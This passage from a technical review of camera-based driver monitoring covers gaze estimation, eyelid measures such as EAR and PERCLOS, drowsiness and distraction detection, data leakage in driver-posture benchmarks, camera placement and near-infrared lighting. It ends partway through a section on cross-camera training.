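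Measuring gaze direction more accurately would not help when a driver holds a phone directly between the eyes and the road, because the phone and the road lie in the same direction. The eyes turn inwards to look at the phone, which could in principle reveal it, but at 55 cm each eye turns only about 3°, less than the typical error. A system therefore has to detect such a phone as an object.

### Zones of the cabin

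Software can turn a gaze direction into a zone, such as "left mirror" or "centre screen", by extending the line of sight through a three-dimensional model of the cabin until it hits a surface. A classifier can instead predict the zone directly from the face. Cheng and colleagues tested both methods on nine zones, using three flat planes in place of a cabin model. The classifier scored 79.4% on average, the method based on estimated gaze direction scored 75.3%, and a combination of the two scored 81.8%.

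| Zone | Score of the combined method |
|---|---|
| Left mirror | 96.9% |
| Steering wheel | 92.0% |
| Left side of windscreen | 89.7% |
| Handbrake | 86.9% |
| Instrument panel | 77.5% |
| Centre screen | 77.1% |
| Right mirror | 75.7% |
| Right side of windscreen | 75.4% |
| Rear-view mirror | 42.1% |

The low score for the rear-view mirror may do little harm if the network mostly confuses it with the windscreen, since looking at either is part of driving. Confusing the centre screen with the windscreen would be worse. A carmaker knows the exact geometry of its cabin, so estimating gaze direction first seems the better choice despite the lower score here. The same gaze network can then be used in several car models, while a zone classifier learns only one layout.

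Cao and colleagues also identify which object outside the car the driver is looking at. A second camera films the road, software divides its image into vehicles, people, road and so on, and a calibration for each recording maps the gaze onto that image. On Look Both Ways, the system identified the right target 79.92% of the time for objects relevant to driving and 85.58% for the road itself. When choosing between nearby candidates, it also takes into account how likely drivers are to look at each kind of object. This is a safety problem because a system that treats pedestrians as likely targets may wrongly record that a driver saw a pedestrian when the driver looked just past them.

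### Owl and lizard movements

Drivers look away either by turning the head, called an owl movement, or by moving only the eyes, called a lizard movement. An owl movement changes the whole image of the face, while a lizard movement changes only a few pixels. For example, if the camera records two pixels per millimetre, turning the head 16° moves the tip of the nose, which is about 10 cm from the axis of the neck, by 28 mm, or 55 pixels. Turning only the eyes by the same angle moves the iris about 3 mm, or 7 pixels. A reflection on the driver's glasses can also hide the iris.

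A system that measures only head pose misses lizard movements, in which the eyes move but the head stays still. A gaze network may also miss nearly all of them if it learns to rely on the head. Cheng and colleagues compared two networks with nearly equal mean errors, 7.04° and 7.06°. The first, which also used fine detail from its early layers, was accurate to within 2° in 17.6% of images, compared with 11.7% for the second. They attribute the difference to the second network's greater depth, which made it more likely to miss the small eye region. When the subjects wore sunglasses, the best network's mean error rose to 16.41°, about the angle between the road and the instrument cluster.

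This weakness matters because people tend to move only their eyes when they look at targets close to straight ahead, such as the instrument cluster or a phone held high. *From Laboratory to Road* (2026) analyses 30 minutes of natural driving, in which about 80% of gaze fell within a window 40° wide and 20° high. Enlarged crops of the eyes give a network more detail, but one eye may disappear from view when the head turns far. Safety-rating bodies test eye movements and head turns separately, so poor performance on eye movements is visible even if a system handles head turns well.

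When a person looks down, the upper eyelid moves down with the eye and covers part of the iris, so a driver reading a phone in their lap can look drowsy.

### Eye aspect ratio and PERCLOS

The eye aspect ratio is a simple measure of how open an eye is. *Association of Visual-Based Signals with Electroencephalography Patterns in Enhancing the Drowsiness Detection* calculates it from six keypoints: the corners P1 and P4, the upper-lid points P2 and P3, and the lower-lid points P6 and P5 beneath them.

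Eye aspect ratio = (|P2 − P6| + |P3 − P5|) / (2 × |P1 − P4|)

If an eye is 30 pixels wide and the gap between the lids is 9 pixels at both measuring points, the eye aspect ratio (EAR) is (9 + 9) / (2 × 30), or 0.30. If both gaps shrink to 5 pixels, the ratio falls to 0.17. Past studies counted an eye as closed below thresholds ranging from 0.16 to 0.28. No single threshold suits everyone, partly because eyelid shape varies. *Improving Driver Drowsiness Detection via Personalized EAR/MAR Thresholds and CNN-Based Classification* (2026) reports that setting thresholds for each driver before the drive raised accuracy by 2 to 3%.

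The ratio also changes when the head turns, because the eye looks narrower while the gap between the lids stays the same. With the head turned 40°, the eye in this example would appear 23 pixels wide. With gaps of 5 pixels, its ratio would be 0.22 instead of 0.17, so a system with a threshold of 0.20 would count it as open.

Wolter, Berrio Perez and Shan (2025), in *Blinking Beyond EAR*, propose measuring the angle between the lids instead. They use estimated depth to fit one plane to the upper lid's keypoints and another to the lower lid's. On computer-generated faces with the lids fixed at 60°, the angle varied much less with the viewpoint than the eye aspect ratio did. However, the method was least accurate for closed eyes, which matter most for detecting sleepiness. With the lids fully shut, the measured angle averaged 18.3° across viewpoints, just under the 20° below which the researchers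 count an eye as closed.

PERCLOS is the share of time that the eyes are mostly closed, usually meaning that the lids cover at least 80% of the pupil. At 30 frames a second, one minute contains 1,800 frames. Two invented minutes show the calculation:

| | Alert driver | Sleepy driver |
|---|---|---|
| Blinks | 10, each closed for 3 frames | 8, each closed for 12 frames |
| Long closures | None | 2, each lasting 45 frames (1.5 seconds) |
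| Closed frames | 30 | 96 + 90 = 186 |
| PERCLOS | 30 / 1,800 = 1.7% | 186 / 1,800 = 10.3% |

The two drivers blink about equally often, but the sleepy driver's blinks last longer. If the alert driver also looks down at a phone for six seconds and the software mistakes the lowered lids for closed eyes, the number of frames counted as closed rises to 210 and PERCLOS to 11.7%, higher than the sleepy driver's. A system therefore needs to check gaze before it counts a closure. It should also respond to each long closure immediately instead of waiting for the minute to end.

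Blinks can provide more information if the camera is fast enough to separate the closing, closed and reopening phases. In Wolter and colleagues' generated videos, their blink detector scored 95% at 30 frames a second but only 51% at 10. Even when the frame rate rose from 30 to 50, the measured closing time fell by 32%, so a threshold chosen with one camera may not suit another.

### Sleepiness in people the system has not seen

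Recognising closed eyes is now fairly easy, and the personalised-threshold study reports 99.1% accuracy for a convolutional network that does it. It is much harder to tell whether a person the system was not trained on is sleepy. The UTA-RLDD dataset has about 30 hours of video of 60 people who were alert, slightly sleepy or drowsy. In 2019, a neural network from the dataset's creators correctly classified 65.2% of videos of people left out of its training. Wolter and colleagues used the same division with a simpler classifier based only on blinks and reached 52.5%, compared with about 33% for guessing.

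Their accuracy rose to 80.4% when they dropped the middle class and classified drivers only as alert or drowsy. But a warning would be most useful in that middle class, when the driver is slightly sleepy and can still plan a stop. The videos last about ten minutes each, so if the system makes errors equally often in both remaining classes, an alert driver would get about 1.2 false alarms an hour.

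Much higher scores are common. *Real-Time Drivers' Drowsiness Detection and Analysis through Deep Learning* (2025) reports a test accuracy of 99.6% on NTHU-DDD, another widely used dataset. In *A Subject-Independent Temporal Framework for Behavioural Eye-Based Driver Drowsiness Detection*, Ajayi, Kurien and colleagues (2026) used images of four drivers from that dataset. They trained on three drivers and tested on the fourth, repeating this until each driver had been tested. They call their accuracy modest and caution against treating the method as ready for use. Logistic regression, a simple statistical method, had the highest mean accuracy, and networks designed for sequences did not consistently beat simpler methods. The sequences had at most 30 frames, about a second of video, which can contain a long blink but not a gradual change in blinking.

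### How researchers label sleepiness

An accuracy figure for sleepiness detection measures agreement with labels, and each labelling method has its own weakness. NTHU-DDD, like some other datasets, uses acted drowsiness, so a network trained on it may miss a driver who becomes drowsy without obvious signs.

Many other datasets use the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, on which people rate themselves from 1, "extremely alert", to 9, "fighting sleep". *UL-DD* (2025) contains 40-minute recordings of 19 people who rated themselves every four minutes while playing a truck-driving game. At 30 frames a second, each rating would have to cover 7,200 frames, during which the player could nod off and recover. Asking for a rating may also rouse people, and sleepy people may misjudge their own state. Deans and colleagues note that the EU's drowsiness rules require a warning by level 8, "sleepy, some effort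 to keep awake". Level 7 is "sleepy, no effort to keep awake", so the boundary depends on whether the driver feels that effort, which a camera may be unable to detect.

Observers can instead rate videos of the face, as they did for 27 drivers in one of the datasets in *Towards Generalizable Drowsiness Monitoring with Physiological Sensors* (2025). Their ratings can follow changes in drowsiness more closely than occasional questions can. But observers see the same drooping eyelids as the network, and both would miss a sleepy driver who looks awake, so a high score may only mean that the network agrees with the observers.

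Brain recordings avoid this circularity because scalp electrodes measure changes in brain activity regardless of how the face looks. But they are impractical in everyday driving, so studies that use them tend to be small and take place in simulators. A sensible test would collect both self-ratings and brain recordings from the same drivers, and report separately how well the camera matches each.

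### Alcohol

A camera can detect effects of alcohol such as altered eye movements or drooping lids, but it cannot measure alcohol in the blood. Because these effects may also come from tiredness, medication or illness, they may be enough for a general warning that the driver seems impaired, but not to identify the cause.

The evidence is too thin to give a dependable detection rate for impairment by alcohol or drugs. Euro NCAP recommends minimum rates for sleep and distraction but, as Deans and colleagues found, none for this kind of impairment. NHTSA, which is considering a rule on technology to prevent drunk driving, reported in 2024 that it had little data on which sensors would detect impairment most accurately. Drunkenness should be easier to label than sleepiness because a breath test gives an objective reading. Recording realistic driving is harder, because researchers cannot send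 drunk people onto public roads.

False alarms are a serious obstacle to any response stronger than a warning. Suppose 1 in 100 drivers is over the alcohol limit, and a camera flags 60% of them and 5% of sober drivers. Out of 10,000 drivers, it flags 60 who are over the limit and 495 who are sober. If cars refused to start for flagged drivers, about nine in ten of the drivers stopped would be sober.

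### Eyes on the road, mind elsewhere

Where drivers look within the road scene may indicate cognitive distraction, since attentive drivers tend to scan widely while distracted ones keep their gaze in a smaller area. Zhang, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *EyeCue*, trained a network to detect such distraction from video of the road and a record of where the driver looked. It classified 74.38% of short clips correctly in a test with equal numbers of attentive and distracted clips.

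This is better than guessing but far from accurate enough for a usable warning. When Zhang and colleagues tested on a data source left out of training, accuracy fell to between 60% and 68%. In their full collection, 22% of clips show distraction. At that rate, if the network were right 74% of the time on clips with and without distraction alike, more than half of its warnings would be false.

The distraction labels are weaker than those for sleepiness because nobody measured what the drivers were thinking about. Two annotators watched each clip and judged from the gaze and the scene whether the driver was distracted, and an expert checked their answers. The annotators agreed more than 98% of the time, but this shows only that they applied the same rules. An ordinary video network that received no gaze data still reached 66.80%, so part of the score may reflect which scenes the annotators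 associated with distraction.

EyeCue would probably do worse with a cabin camera, because its gaze records came from existing eye-tracking datasets. Its accuracy dropped to 70.04% when the network used a larger area around each gaze point. A cabin camera with an error of 6.71° would misplace the gaze by about 2.4 metres at 20 metres away, enough to confuse a pedestrian with a parked car. The camera might be better at measuring how widely the driver looks around, since a constant error shifts every point equally and leaves the spread unchanged. But an older method based on gaze patterns alone scored 66.12% on the full collection, and 49.39%, no better than chance, on the largest source when Zhang and colleagues left that source out of training.

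## Testing on drivers the network has not seen

Many published scores above 95% for classifying driver posture come from tests on people who were also in the training images. On new drivers, similar networks have scored from 5 to more than 50 percentage points lower. A buyer should therefore ask for results from a driver-disjoint split, in which no driver appears in both the training and the test images. Even those results may come from tests on only five or six people.

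### Near-copies in the test

Researchers usually film drivers and save the video frames as separate images. At 30 frames a second, a driver holding a phone barely moves from one frame to the next. If researchers pick 80% of the frames at random for training and keep the rest for testing, the chance that both neighbours of a test frame are also in the test set is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, so 96% of test frames have an immediate neighbour in the training set. A program could then score well by finding the most similar training image and copying its label, without detecting a phone. Engineers call this leakage, because information about the test answers has reached the training data.

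The driver's clothes make the problem worse because they let the network learn a rule that works only for that driver. A red shirt alone doesn't reveal the posture, since the driver wears it in every scene. But if the driver rolled up a sleeve just before the texting scenes, the network can label all of them by the combination of a red shirt and a bare forearm.

How much the training and test images share depends on what the researchers keep together when they divide them:

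| Kept together | What training and test images can still share |
|---|---|
| Nothing (single images at random) | Recording, driver, car and camera |
| Each recording | Driver, car and camera |
| Each driver | Car and camera |
| Each image set | Little beyond the list of postures |

Carmakers' engineers make the same mistake. In interviews for *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (2026), one engineer described pooling images from several vehicles and splitting them at random, 70% for training and 30% for validation. Another said that constantly re-splitting the data had left no valid test set. The problem can be hard to spot in research papers because many omit details such as how they divided the data, according to *Rethinking the Evaluation of Driver Behavior Analysis Approaches*.

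Researchers may also keep using a flawed split so that their results are comparable with earlier work. *Real-Time Driver State Monitoring Using a CNN Based Spatio-Temporal Approach* (2019) used the official split of an early image set to compare its method with existing ones, although the same drivers appear in both the training and test sets.

### The main image sets

| Image set | Drivers | Images | Labels | Recording |
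|---|---|---|---|---|
| State Farm | 26 | 22,424 | 10 | Video frames from a fixed dashboard camera |
| AUC, 2019 version | 44 | 14,478 | 10 | Video frames from two cameras in five cars |
| 100-Driver | 100 | Over 470,000 | 22 | 79 hours in five vehicles |
| EZZ2021 | 9 | About 29,200 | 10 | Real cars |

State Farm, an American insurer, released its images in 2016 for a contest on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. The figures in the table are for the labelled part of this set. AUC stands for the American University in Cairo, whose set extends the images of 31 people that Abouelnaga and colleagues collected. The larger version has 44 drivers, 37 of them from Egypt. *100 Driver A Large Scale Diverse Dataset for Distracted Driver Classification* describes the largest of these sets. Celona et al. (2026) also use it to test networks on a camera left out of training.

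The postures in State Farm and AUC are largely staged. State Farm has nearly equal numbers of images for most postures, which would not happen in ordinary driving. In AUC, 37% of the images show someone calling or texting, whereas observers on American roads saw 4.5% of drivers handling a device. SAM-DD, the Singapore set that Miyata and colleagues used to test CLIP, also contains staged distractions. So none of these sets can give a realistic false alarm rate per hour.

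The State Farm download includes a file, driver_imgs_list.csv, that gives the driver and posture for each training image, as the file list in *Machine Learning Capstone Project* shows. Inoshita (2025) is therefore wrong to write in *C-DIRA* that State Farm supplies no driver identities. Kaggle's test set contains only drivers who are absent from the training set, according to a passage from the competition page quoted in the forum thread *Statefarm kaggle comp*. But Kaggle released no labels for the test images, so researchers split the labelled images themselves, often at random.

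Suppliers may not be allowed to test a product on these images. The terms on MI-AUC's *Distracted Driver Dataset*, the official page for the Cairo images, define testing a commercial system as commercial use. State Farm restricted its images to use in the competition.

### The same network on familiar and new drivers

Eraqi, Saad and colleagues (2019), in *Driver Distraction Identification with an Ensemble of Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested networks on the AUC images using both a random split and a split by driver. The team, which included all three researchers who had collected the first version of the dataset, acknowledged that the random split made the task much easier. They noted that Baheti and colleagues had used the same split, so both groups' scores of about 96% came from tests on drivers who also appeared in the training images. For the harder test, they trained on 38 drivers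 and tested on the other six.

*Enhancing Cross-Dataset Performance in Distracted Driver Detection using Body Part Activity Recognition* (Zandamela, 2024), a University of Cape Town thesis, provides a second comparison on AUC. The validation images probably came from the training drivers, while the test images showed new drivers.

| Network | Familiar drivers | New drivers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
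| Inception V3 | 95.17% | 90.07% | Eraqi and colleagues |
| ResNet50 | 97.30% | 40.97% | Zandamela |
| EfficientNetB0 | 97.80% | 34.64% | Zandamela |
| EfficientNetB0 with keypoints | 94.00% | 53.79% | Zandamela |

Neither comparison isolates the effect of new drivers. The 95.17% for Inception V3 is identical to the figure Abouelnaga and colleagues published in 2017, so it probably comes from the earlier, smaller set of images. Eraqi and colleagues trained a ResNet50 that scored 81.70% on new drivers, twice what Zandamela's scored. Much of the 56-point drop in his results must therefore have a cause other than the change of drivers, perhaps his training settings, which he did not optimise for each image set. A drop of 5 to 20 points seems a better guess for a well-trained network.

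A drop of that size can still mean many more false alarms. The combined networks of Eraqi and colleagues labelled 4.7% of safe-driving images as some kind of distraction on the random split, while Inception V3 did so for 12.4% on new drivers.

Mofid, Bayrooti and Ravi (2020), in *Keep Your AI-es on the Road*, found the problem in their work on State Farm. They began with a random split, found the results "too good", and started again with five of the 26 drivers held out. On those five, their basic ResNet50 had an F1 score of only 0.577. The low score may be partly because they trained only the last layers and kept the other layers' weights from pretraining on everyday photographs.

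Their network, tested on unfamiliar drivers, labelled more than a third of the hair and makeup images as phone calls. Baheti and colleagues' network, tested on familiar drivers, made this mistake in none of 301 images. Both networks had "hair and makeup" among their ten labels, so including the label does not by itself prevent the confusion. Baheti and colleagues' network may have distinguished the two gestures partly by recognising the recordings.

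Mofid and colleagues then tried to make the network less dependent on individual drivers by adding altered copies of the training images. Randomly rotating the copies and changing their brightness and colour raised the F1 score to 0.636. Adding copies with blurred faces and copies with everything except skin blacked out raised it further, to 0.662. In a separate trial, blurring faces in both the training and the test images lowered the basic network's score from 0.577 to 0.546, which suggests that the face carries useful information about posture. They compared all seven versions on the same five drivers, so the best score is probably a little too high.

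### Training on one image set and testing on another

A driver-disjoint split may still use the same cars and cameras for training and testing. Zandamela went further by training six methods on each of three image sets and testing each trained network on all three. The table gives accuracy for ResNet50, which uses the whole image, and for the method that adds keypoints. Guessing among the ten postures would score about 10%.

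| Method and training set | EZZ2021 test | AUC test | State Farm test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, EZZ2021 | 96.18% | 27.93% | 31.15% |
| ResNet50, AUC | 16.27% | 40.97% | 34.64% |
| ResNet50, State Farm | 16.81% | 36.28% | 99.64% |
| With keypoints, EZZ2021 | 85.97% | 52.45% | 78.75% |
| With keypoints, AUC | 48.28% | 53.79% | 56.21% |
| With keypoints, State Farm | 79.92% | 43.80% | 73.91% |

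The two scores above 95% come from tests that included drivers from the training images. On State Farm, ResNet50 scored 99.64% and the keypoint method 73.91%, but on the other two sets ResNet50 averaged 26.55% and the keypoint method 61.86%. Testing on drivers seen in training can therefore reverse the ranking of two methods as well as inflate their scores.

The keypoint method combines two classifiers. A convolutional network classifies the whole image, and a random forest, which takes a vote among many simple decision trees, classifies the positions of the body points. The prediction from the body points gets 60 to 70% of the weight. Body points transfer better to new drivers because a wrist beside the ear has much the same position relative to the head whatever the driver is wearing.

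Zandamela also used Grad-CAM, a technique that marks the parts of an image that most influence a network's answer. To recognize "hair and makeup", ResNet50 relied partly on whether a mirror in front of the driver was open. This is a reasonable clue in State Farm's images, but it fails when drivers do their hair without the mirror or leave the mirror open while driving.

### A remedy based on body parts

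Zandamela trained a YOLOv7 detector to find the driver's head and hands and label what each was doing, such as "eyes off the road" or "one hand on the wheel", so that the car's interior and the driver's clothes would not influence the result. A fixed rule then classifies the driver as safe if their eyes are on the road and both hands are on the wheel, and as distracted otherwise. This test therefore has two classes instead of ten.

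He labelled 4,346 State Farm images by hand, which took a month and three weeks. He chose State Farm because he believed it had 44 drivers and AUC only 26, but he seems to have swapped the two figures. He ran a further test on 510 images from the CSIR, a South African research organisation, showing five drivers in different vehicles.

| Test set | Body parts: accuracy | Body parts: F1 for safe driving | ResNet50: accuracy | ResNet50: F1 for safe driving |
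|---|---|---|---|---|
| State Farm | 96.62% | 0.86 | 95.91% | 0.79 |
| EZZ2021 | 90.91% | 0.36 | 82.33% | 0.05 |
| AUC | 91.62% | 0.75 | 79.70% | 0.00 |
| CSIR | 62.63% | 0.42 | 53.80% | 0.02 |

The F1 scores are more informative than accuracy here. ResNet50 identified no safe-driving image in AUC correctly, so all its correct answers were "distracted". A program that always answered "distracted" would have at least matched its 79.70% accuracy. The body-part method is a real improvement because it raised the F1 score from 0.00 to 0.75 without training on any AUC images.

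The system is still far from ready for use in a car. Its accuracy on the CSIR images was only 62.63%, which Zandamela attributes mainly to poor image quality and difficult lighting. The rule is also too strict for a warning system, because it counts a driver with one hand on the gear lever as distracted. The detector's labels are probably more useful than the rule, since an engineer can combine them differently without retraining the network.

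### Adversarial training and held-out clusters

Another approach is to remove clues to the driver's identity from inside the network. Inoshita does this with adversarial training, in which two parts of a network learn towards opposite goals. This training requires a label for each driver or setting. Inoshita believed the State Farm dataset had no such labels, so he created substitutes.

A network already trained on everyday photographs turns each image into a list of numbers, and k-means clustering then groups similar lists. The algorithm places a chosen number of centres, assigns each image to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its images and repeats the last two steps. To choose the number of clusters, Inoshita compared each image's average distance to the other images in its cluster, a, with its average distance to those in the nearest other cluster, b. The silhouette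 score is (b − a) divided by the larger of the two, so an image with a = 2 and b = 5 scores 0.6. The average score was highest with 30 clusters.

During training, one small classifier predicts the posture from the shared features and another predicts the cluster. Each learns to reduce its own error as usual, but the training program reverses the sign of the cluster classifier's error signal as the signal passes back into the shared layers. Suppose that raising one shared weight would increase the posture error at a rate of 0.1 and reduce the cluster error at a rate of 0.4. If both errors count equally, ordinary training would add 0.1 and −0.4 to get −0.3, and would raise the weight. With the sign reversed, the sum is 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5, so training lowers the weight. Over many steps, the shared features should lose the information that distinguishes clusters and keep the information that distinguishes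 postures.

On a random split, C-DIRA scored 99.2%, or about 18 errors in roughly 2,240 test images. MobileNetV3-small, the ordinary small network it builds on, scored 99.5% (about 11 errors), and C-DIRA without adversarial training scored 98.7% (about 29 errors). Such small differences on drivers seen in training are almost no evidence of how the networks would perform on new drivers.

Inoshita also left out one cluster at a time, trained on the other 29 and tested on the missing one. C-DIRA did about as well as MobileNetV3-small on large and medium clusters and considerably better on small ones. This is more relevant evidence, but one driver's images may fall into several clusters, for instance because reaching behind changes the picture more than a change of driver does. The network may therefore still have trained on the people in the test. If the clusters partly follow posture, the reversal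 may also remove information the network needs. Inoshita acknowledges that the clusters may not match the real differences between settings. Repeating the experiment with State Farm's 26 driver identities would settle most of these doubts.

### What 22,424 images are worth

Images of the same driver are not independent evidence. If the network fails on one image of a person with unusually long sleeves, it will probably fail on others of that person. The correlation ρ measures how strongly the network's results on images of the same driver are related, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical).

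Suppose each driver has m images and each result has variance σ². The variance of one driver's average is then σ²(1 + (m − 1)ρ) / m, because each result varies together with the m − 1 others. Averaging over all drivers, with n images in total, gives σ²(1 + (m − 1)ρ) / n. For independent images the variance would be σ² / n, so the correlated images are worth only as much as this number of independent ones:

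Effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The State Farm dataset has 22,424 labelled images of 26 drivers, or about 862 each. With ρ = 0.1, the effective sample size is 22,424 / (1 + 861 × 0.1), or about 257. The table also shows the 95% margin of error for a network with 90% accuracy, if each driver is in the test set once.

| ρ | Effective number of images | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22,424 | ±0.4 points |
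| 0.01 | 2,332 | ±1.2 points |
| 0.1 | 257 | ±3.7 points |
| 0.5 | 52 | ±8.2 points |
| 1 | 26 | ±11.5 points |

Researchers can estimate ρ from how much accuracy varies between drivers. At 90% average accuracy, ρ = 0.1 means that drivers' individual scores have a standard deviation of about 9.5 points, which is plausible for posture networks. Filming the same drivers for longer barely helps. With ρ = 0.1, even an unlimited number of images of 26 drivers would be equivalent to only 260 independent images, while doubling the number of drivers would double the effective sample size.

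Driver-disjoint tests are usually much smaller than this. Eraqi and colleagues tested on 1,923 images of six people. With ρ = 0.1, these images carry about as much information as 58 independent ones, and the margin of error around the 90.07% accuracy is nearly 8 points. The 5-point drop from the random split could therefore be partly due to chance, and six other drivers might have produced a much larger drop or none.

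### A procedure for a sound test

1. **Divide by driver.** Record the driver, car and date for every image before dividing anything, and keep all of a driver's images together, including those from other days. *DriveDNA* (2026), a dataset for identifying driving style, has a good design to copy, with 212 drivers for training, 45 for validation and 45 for testing. If there are too few drivers for this, hold out a few at a time and rotate until everyone has been in the test.

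2. **Make every choice on the validation drivers.** This includes the choice of network, the number of training rounds and the threshold for a warning. Set the final test drivers aside at the start and score them once. If the result leads to changes in the network, the next test needs new drivers.

3. **Look for leaks.** Search for near-identical images on both sides of the split. If driver identities are missing, *Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software* (2024) offers a check, which is to leak 10% and then 20% of the data on purpose and retrain. On a clean split of road images, scores rose by more than 12% at each step, while on a split that already leaked they never rose by more than 5%. These thresholds may not suit cabin images, so a small rise is a reason to investigate and not proof of a leak.

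4. **Test on another image set.** It should come from a different car and camera, and the developer should not adjust the network to it first.

5. **Report every driver's result.** If six drivers score 98, 97, 96, 95, 93 and 61%, the average is 90%, but the system is close to useless for one of them. The report should give the lowest score and the standard deviation, here 14 points, and note whether low scores go with traits such as skin tone or age. It should also give the number of drivers. If a system works for all six people in a test, up to 39% of drivers in general could still be people it fails on, at 95% confidence. With 45 people and no failures, that limit falls to about 6%.

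## Changes in camera position and cabin light

A network that recognises a driver's actions from one camera position can be very inaccurate from another. In a 2026 experiment with 22 actions, accuracy on a camera left out of training was 62.51% for a frontal view by day but only 11.29% for a side view. Average accuracy was lower at night. A carmaker that wants to reuse a network in another car model should therefore keep the camera in the same place relative to the driver, and still collect new recordings in the new car.

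### Where to put the camera

ABI Research, a technology consultancy, lists the dashboard, steering column, centre screen and rear-view mirror as typical places for a driver camera. A roof pillar beside the windscreen is another option.

| Place | Advantage | What blocks or disturbs the view |
|---|---|---|
| Steering column | Close, nearly frontal view of the face | Wheel rim, spokes and hands; moves when the driver adjusts the wheel |
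| Instrument cluster | Nearly frontal and fixed to the car | Wheel rim, spokes and hands |
| Centre screen | Clear of the wheel | An arm reaching for the controls; the far eye disappears when the head turns away |
| Rear-view mirror | Shows hands, lap and passenger | Sun visor or hat brim; moves when the driver adjusts the mirror |
| Roof pillar | Clear of the wheel | A raised arm; the far eye disappears when the head turns away |

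The steering column and instrument cluster are the best places for a camera that measures gaze and eyelids. *A Vision Based System for Monitoring the Loss of Attention* (2015) describes a camera on the column, just behind the wheel, for this reason. From there the camera points slightly upwards, so it can still record part of the eye when the driver looks down. It records little of a phone in the driver's lap, and a camera at the mirror covers that area much better.

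A camera at the mirror position needs a wide lens. Feld, Mirbach and colleagues (2020), in *DFKI Cabin Simulator*, put the minimum field of view at 120° for a camera that covers the whole cabin. An older camera with a 57° field of view cut off the driver's left arm. But a wide lens spreads the same pixels over a larger scene. In an image 1,280 pixels wide, a 3 cm wide eye 70 cm away covers about 63 pixels with a 50° lens and 26 with a 120° lens.

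A camera mounted on a moving part, such as the mirror, also changes angle when a driver adjusts that part. Suppose two drivers' eyes are 60 cm from the mirror and differ in height by 5 cm. Their lines of sight to the mirror differ by 4.8°, so the mirror and the camera in its housing have to tilt by half of that, 2.4°. Unless the software corrects for this, every gaze estimate is off by 2.4°, more than half the 4° margin between the road and a phone held above the wheel. Smart Eye, a supplier of driver-monitoring systems, describes software that compares reference points in the cabin with their expected positions and continuously updates its estimate of where the camera is.

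Adjusting the driver's seat also changes how the driver appears in the image. Feld and colleagues set a seat to its extreme positions and found that reclining the backrest changed both the size and the shape of the driver in the image. Changing the seat's height or sliding it mainly changed the size, and tilting the base had almost no effect. A test with few seat positions should therefore vary the backrest first.

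Carmakers can check much of this before they build a prototype. *Verification of Driver Status Monitoring Camera Position Using Virtual Knowledge-Based Engineering* (Alonso, Lopez Rubio and colleagues, 2023) describes how Ford uses computer models to check whether a proposed camera position meets the system's operating limits. Fleets that add cameras to existing vehicles have less control. Verizon Connect's *Positioning and Aligning the Driver Facing Camera* warns that the mirror or visor can block a camera on the windscreen.

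### Near-infrared light by night and day

Near-infrared lamps work at night because camera sensors respond to wavelengths that people barely see. Most systems use 850 or 940 nanometres. According to *Texture-Shape Bias Balancing for Robust Synthetic-to-Real Semantic Segmentation in Automotive NIR Imagery* (2026), sensors respond better at 850, but the lamp glows faintly red, while its light at 940 is invisible. Water vapour in the air also absorbs much of the sunlight near 940, so sunlight interferes less with the lamp's light at that wavelength.

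The lamp flashes briefly while the shutter is open. At 30 frames a second, each frame lasts 33 milliseconds. If the lamp releases all its energy for a frame in one millisecond and the shutter opens only for that millisecond, the sensor receives as much lamplight as it would over the full frame but only a thirty-third of the sunlight. The short exposure also reduces blur from vibration. A filter over the lens can block most wavelengths other than the lamp's.

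Sunlight contains plenty of near-infrared, so ambient light can still affect near-infrared images in daytime. Hernandez-Ortega (2019), in *Quality-based Pulse Estimation from NIR Face Video with Application to Driver Monitoring*, therefore overstates the case in calling such images highly invariant to ambient light. Suppose the near-infrared lamp alone gives the skin a brightness of 100 and the darker line of the eyelashes 50. Sunlight four times as strong as the lamp would raise these to 500 and 250, but the scale stops at 255, so the camera records 255 and 250. The contrast that marks the edge of the eyelid drops from 50 to 5. Halving the exposure would restore the contrast in the sunlit half of the face, but would leave values of only 50 and 25 in the shaded half.

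Shadows also create false edges. The shadow of a roof pillar across a cheek can trigger the same filters as the outline of the face, and under trees the shadows change from frame to frame. Glasses can reflect the lamp into the camera lens and cover the eye with a white patch. Mounting the lamp further from the lens moves the patch, and two lamps that flash in turn give the software a second image to choose from. *Design and Implementation of Real-time Algorithms for Eye Tracking and PERCLOS Measurement* (2015) recommends a hood over the lens, which keeps out direct light from street lamps and other cars.

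Some frames will still be unusable, and the software needs to detect them. Hernandez-Ortega measured drivers' pulses from video of the face and used a quality score to discard poor segments. In *Occlusion-aware Driver Monitoring System using the Driver Monitoring Dataset*, Cañas, Diez and colleagues (2025) added a check for a blocked face to a system that estimates gaze zones. With such a check, the car can report that monitoring has stopped instead of treating a hidden eye as closed.

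### Training on three cameras and testing on the fourth

*Cross-Camera Distracted Driver Classification Through Feature Disentanglement and Contrastive Learning* (Celona, Bianco and Napoletano, 2026) tested networks on a camera position missing from the training images. The images came from *100-Driver* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022), a dataset in which four cameras filmed each driver at once. Three cameras were in front of the driver, at the left, centre and right, and the fourth was on the right-hand side. The daytime images are in colour and the night images are near-infrared. The labels cover normal driving and 21 other actions, including yawning, smoking, looking down and several kinds of phone use.

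In each round, Celona and colleagues trained on three cameras and tested on the fourth. They trained separate networks for day and night, so their results do not show how well a network trained on daytime images would work at night. They used the dataset's own split into training and test images and did not state whether any drivers appear in both. If any do, accuracy on new drivers would be lower than the figures below.

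Their network, DBMNet, tries to keep the information about the action and discard the information about the camera. It processes an image in four steps:

1. GhostNet, a small convolutional network, turns the image into a list of features, f. It saves computing by deriving some features from others with cheap operations.
2. A view classifier uses f to estimate the probability that the image came from each of the three training cameras. These probabilities form the list p.
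3. For each training camera, the network has learned a list of weights called a view query. It averages the three lists according to the probabilities, w = p · Q, where Q holds the view queries. It then multiplies each feature by its weight, f̂ = w × f.
4. An action classifier turns the adjusted features, f̂, into a score for each of the 22 actions.

Suppose the view classifier gives the three cameras probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If the view queries hold weights of 1.0, 0.5 and 0 for some feature, its combined weight is 0.7 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.8, so a feature value of 2 becomes 1.6. Another feature with weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 gets a combined weight of 0.2, which reduces the same value to 0.4. This lets the network rely on different features for different cameras, but for a new camera it can only mix the weights it learned for the old ones. The view classifier was right 98.54% of the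 time on the training cameras, but that doesn't show that the mixed weights would work well for a new one.

### Two opposing triplet losses
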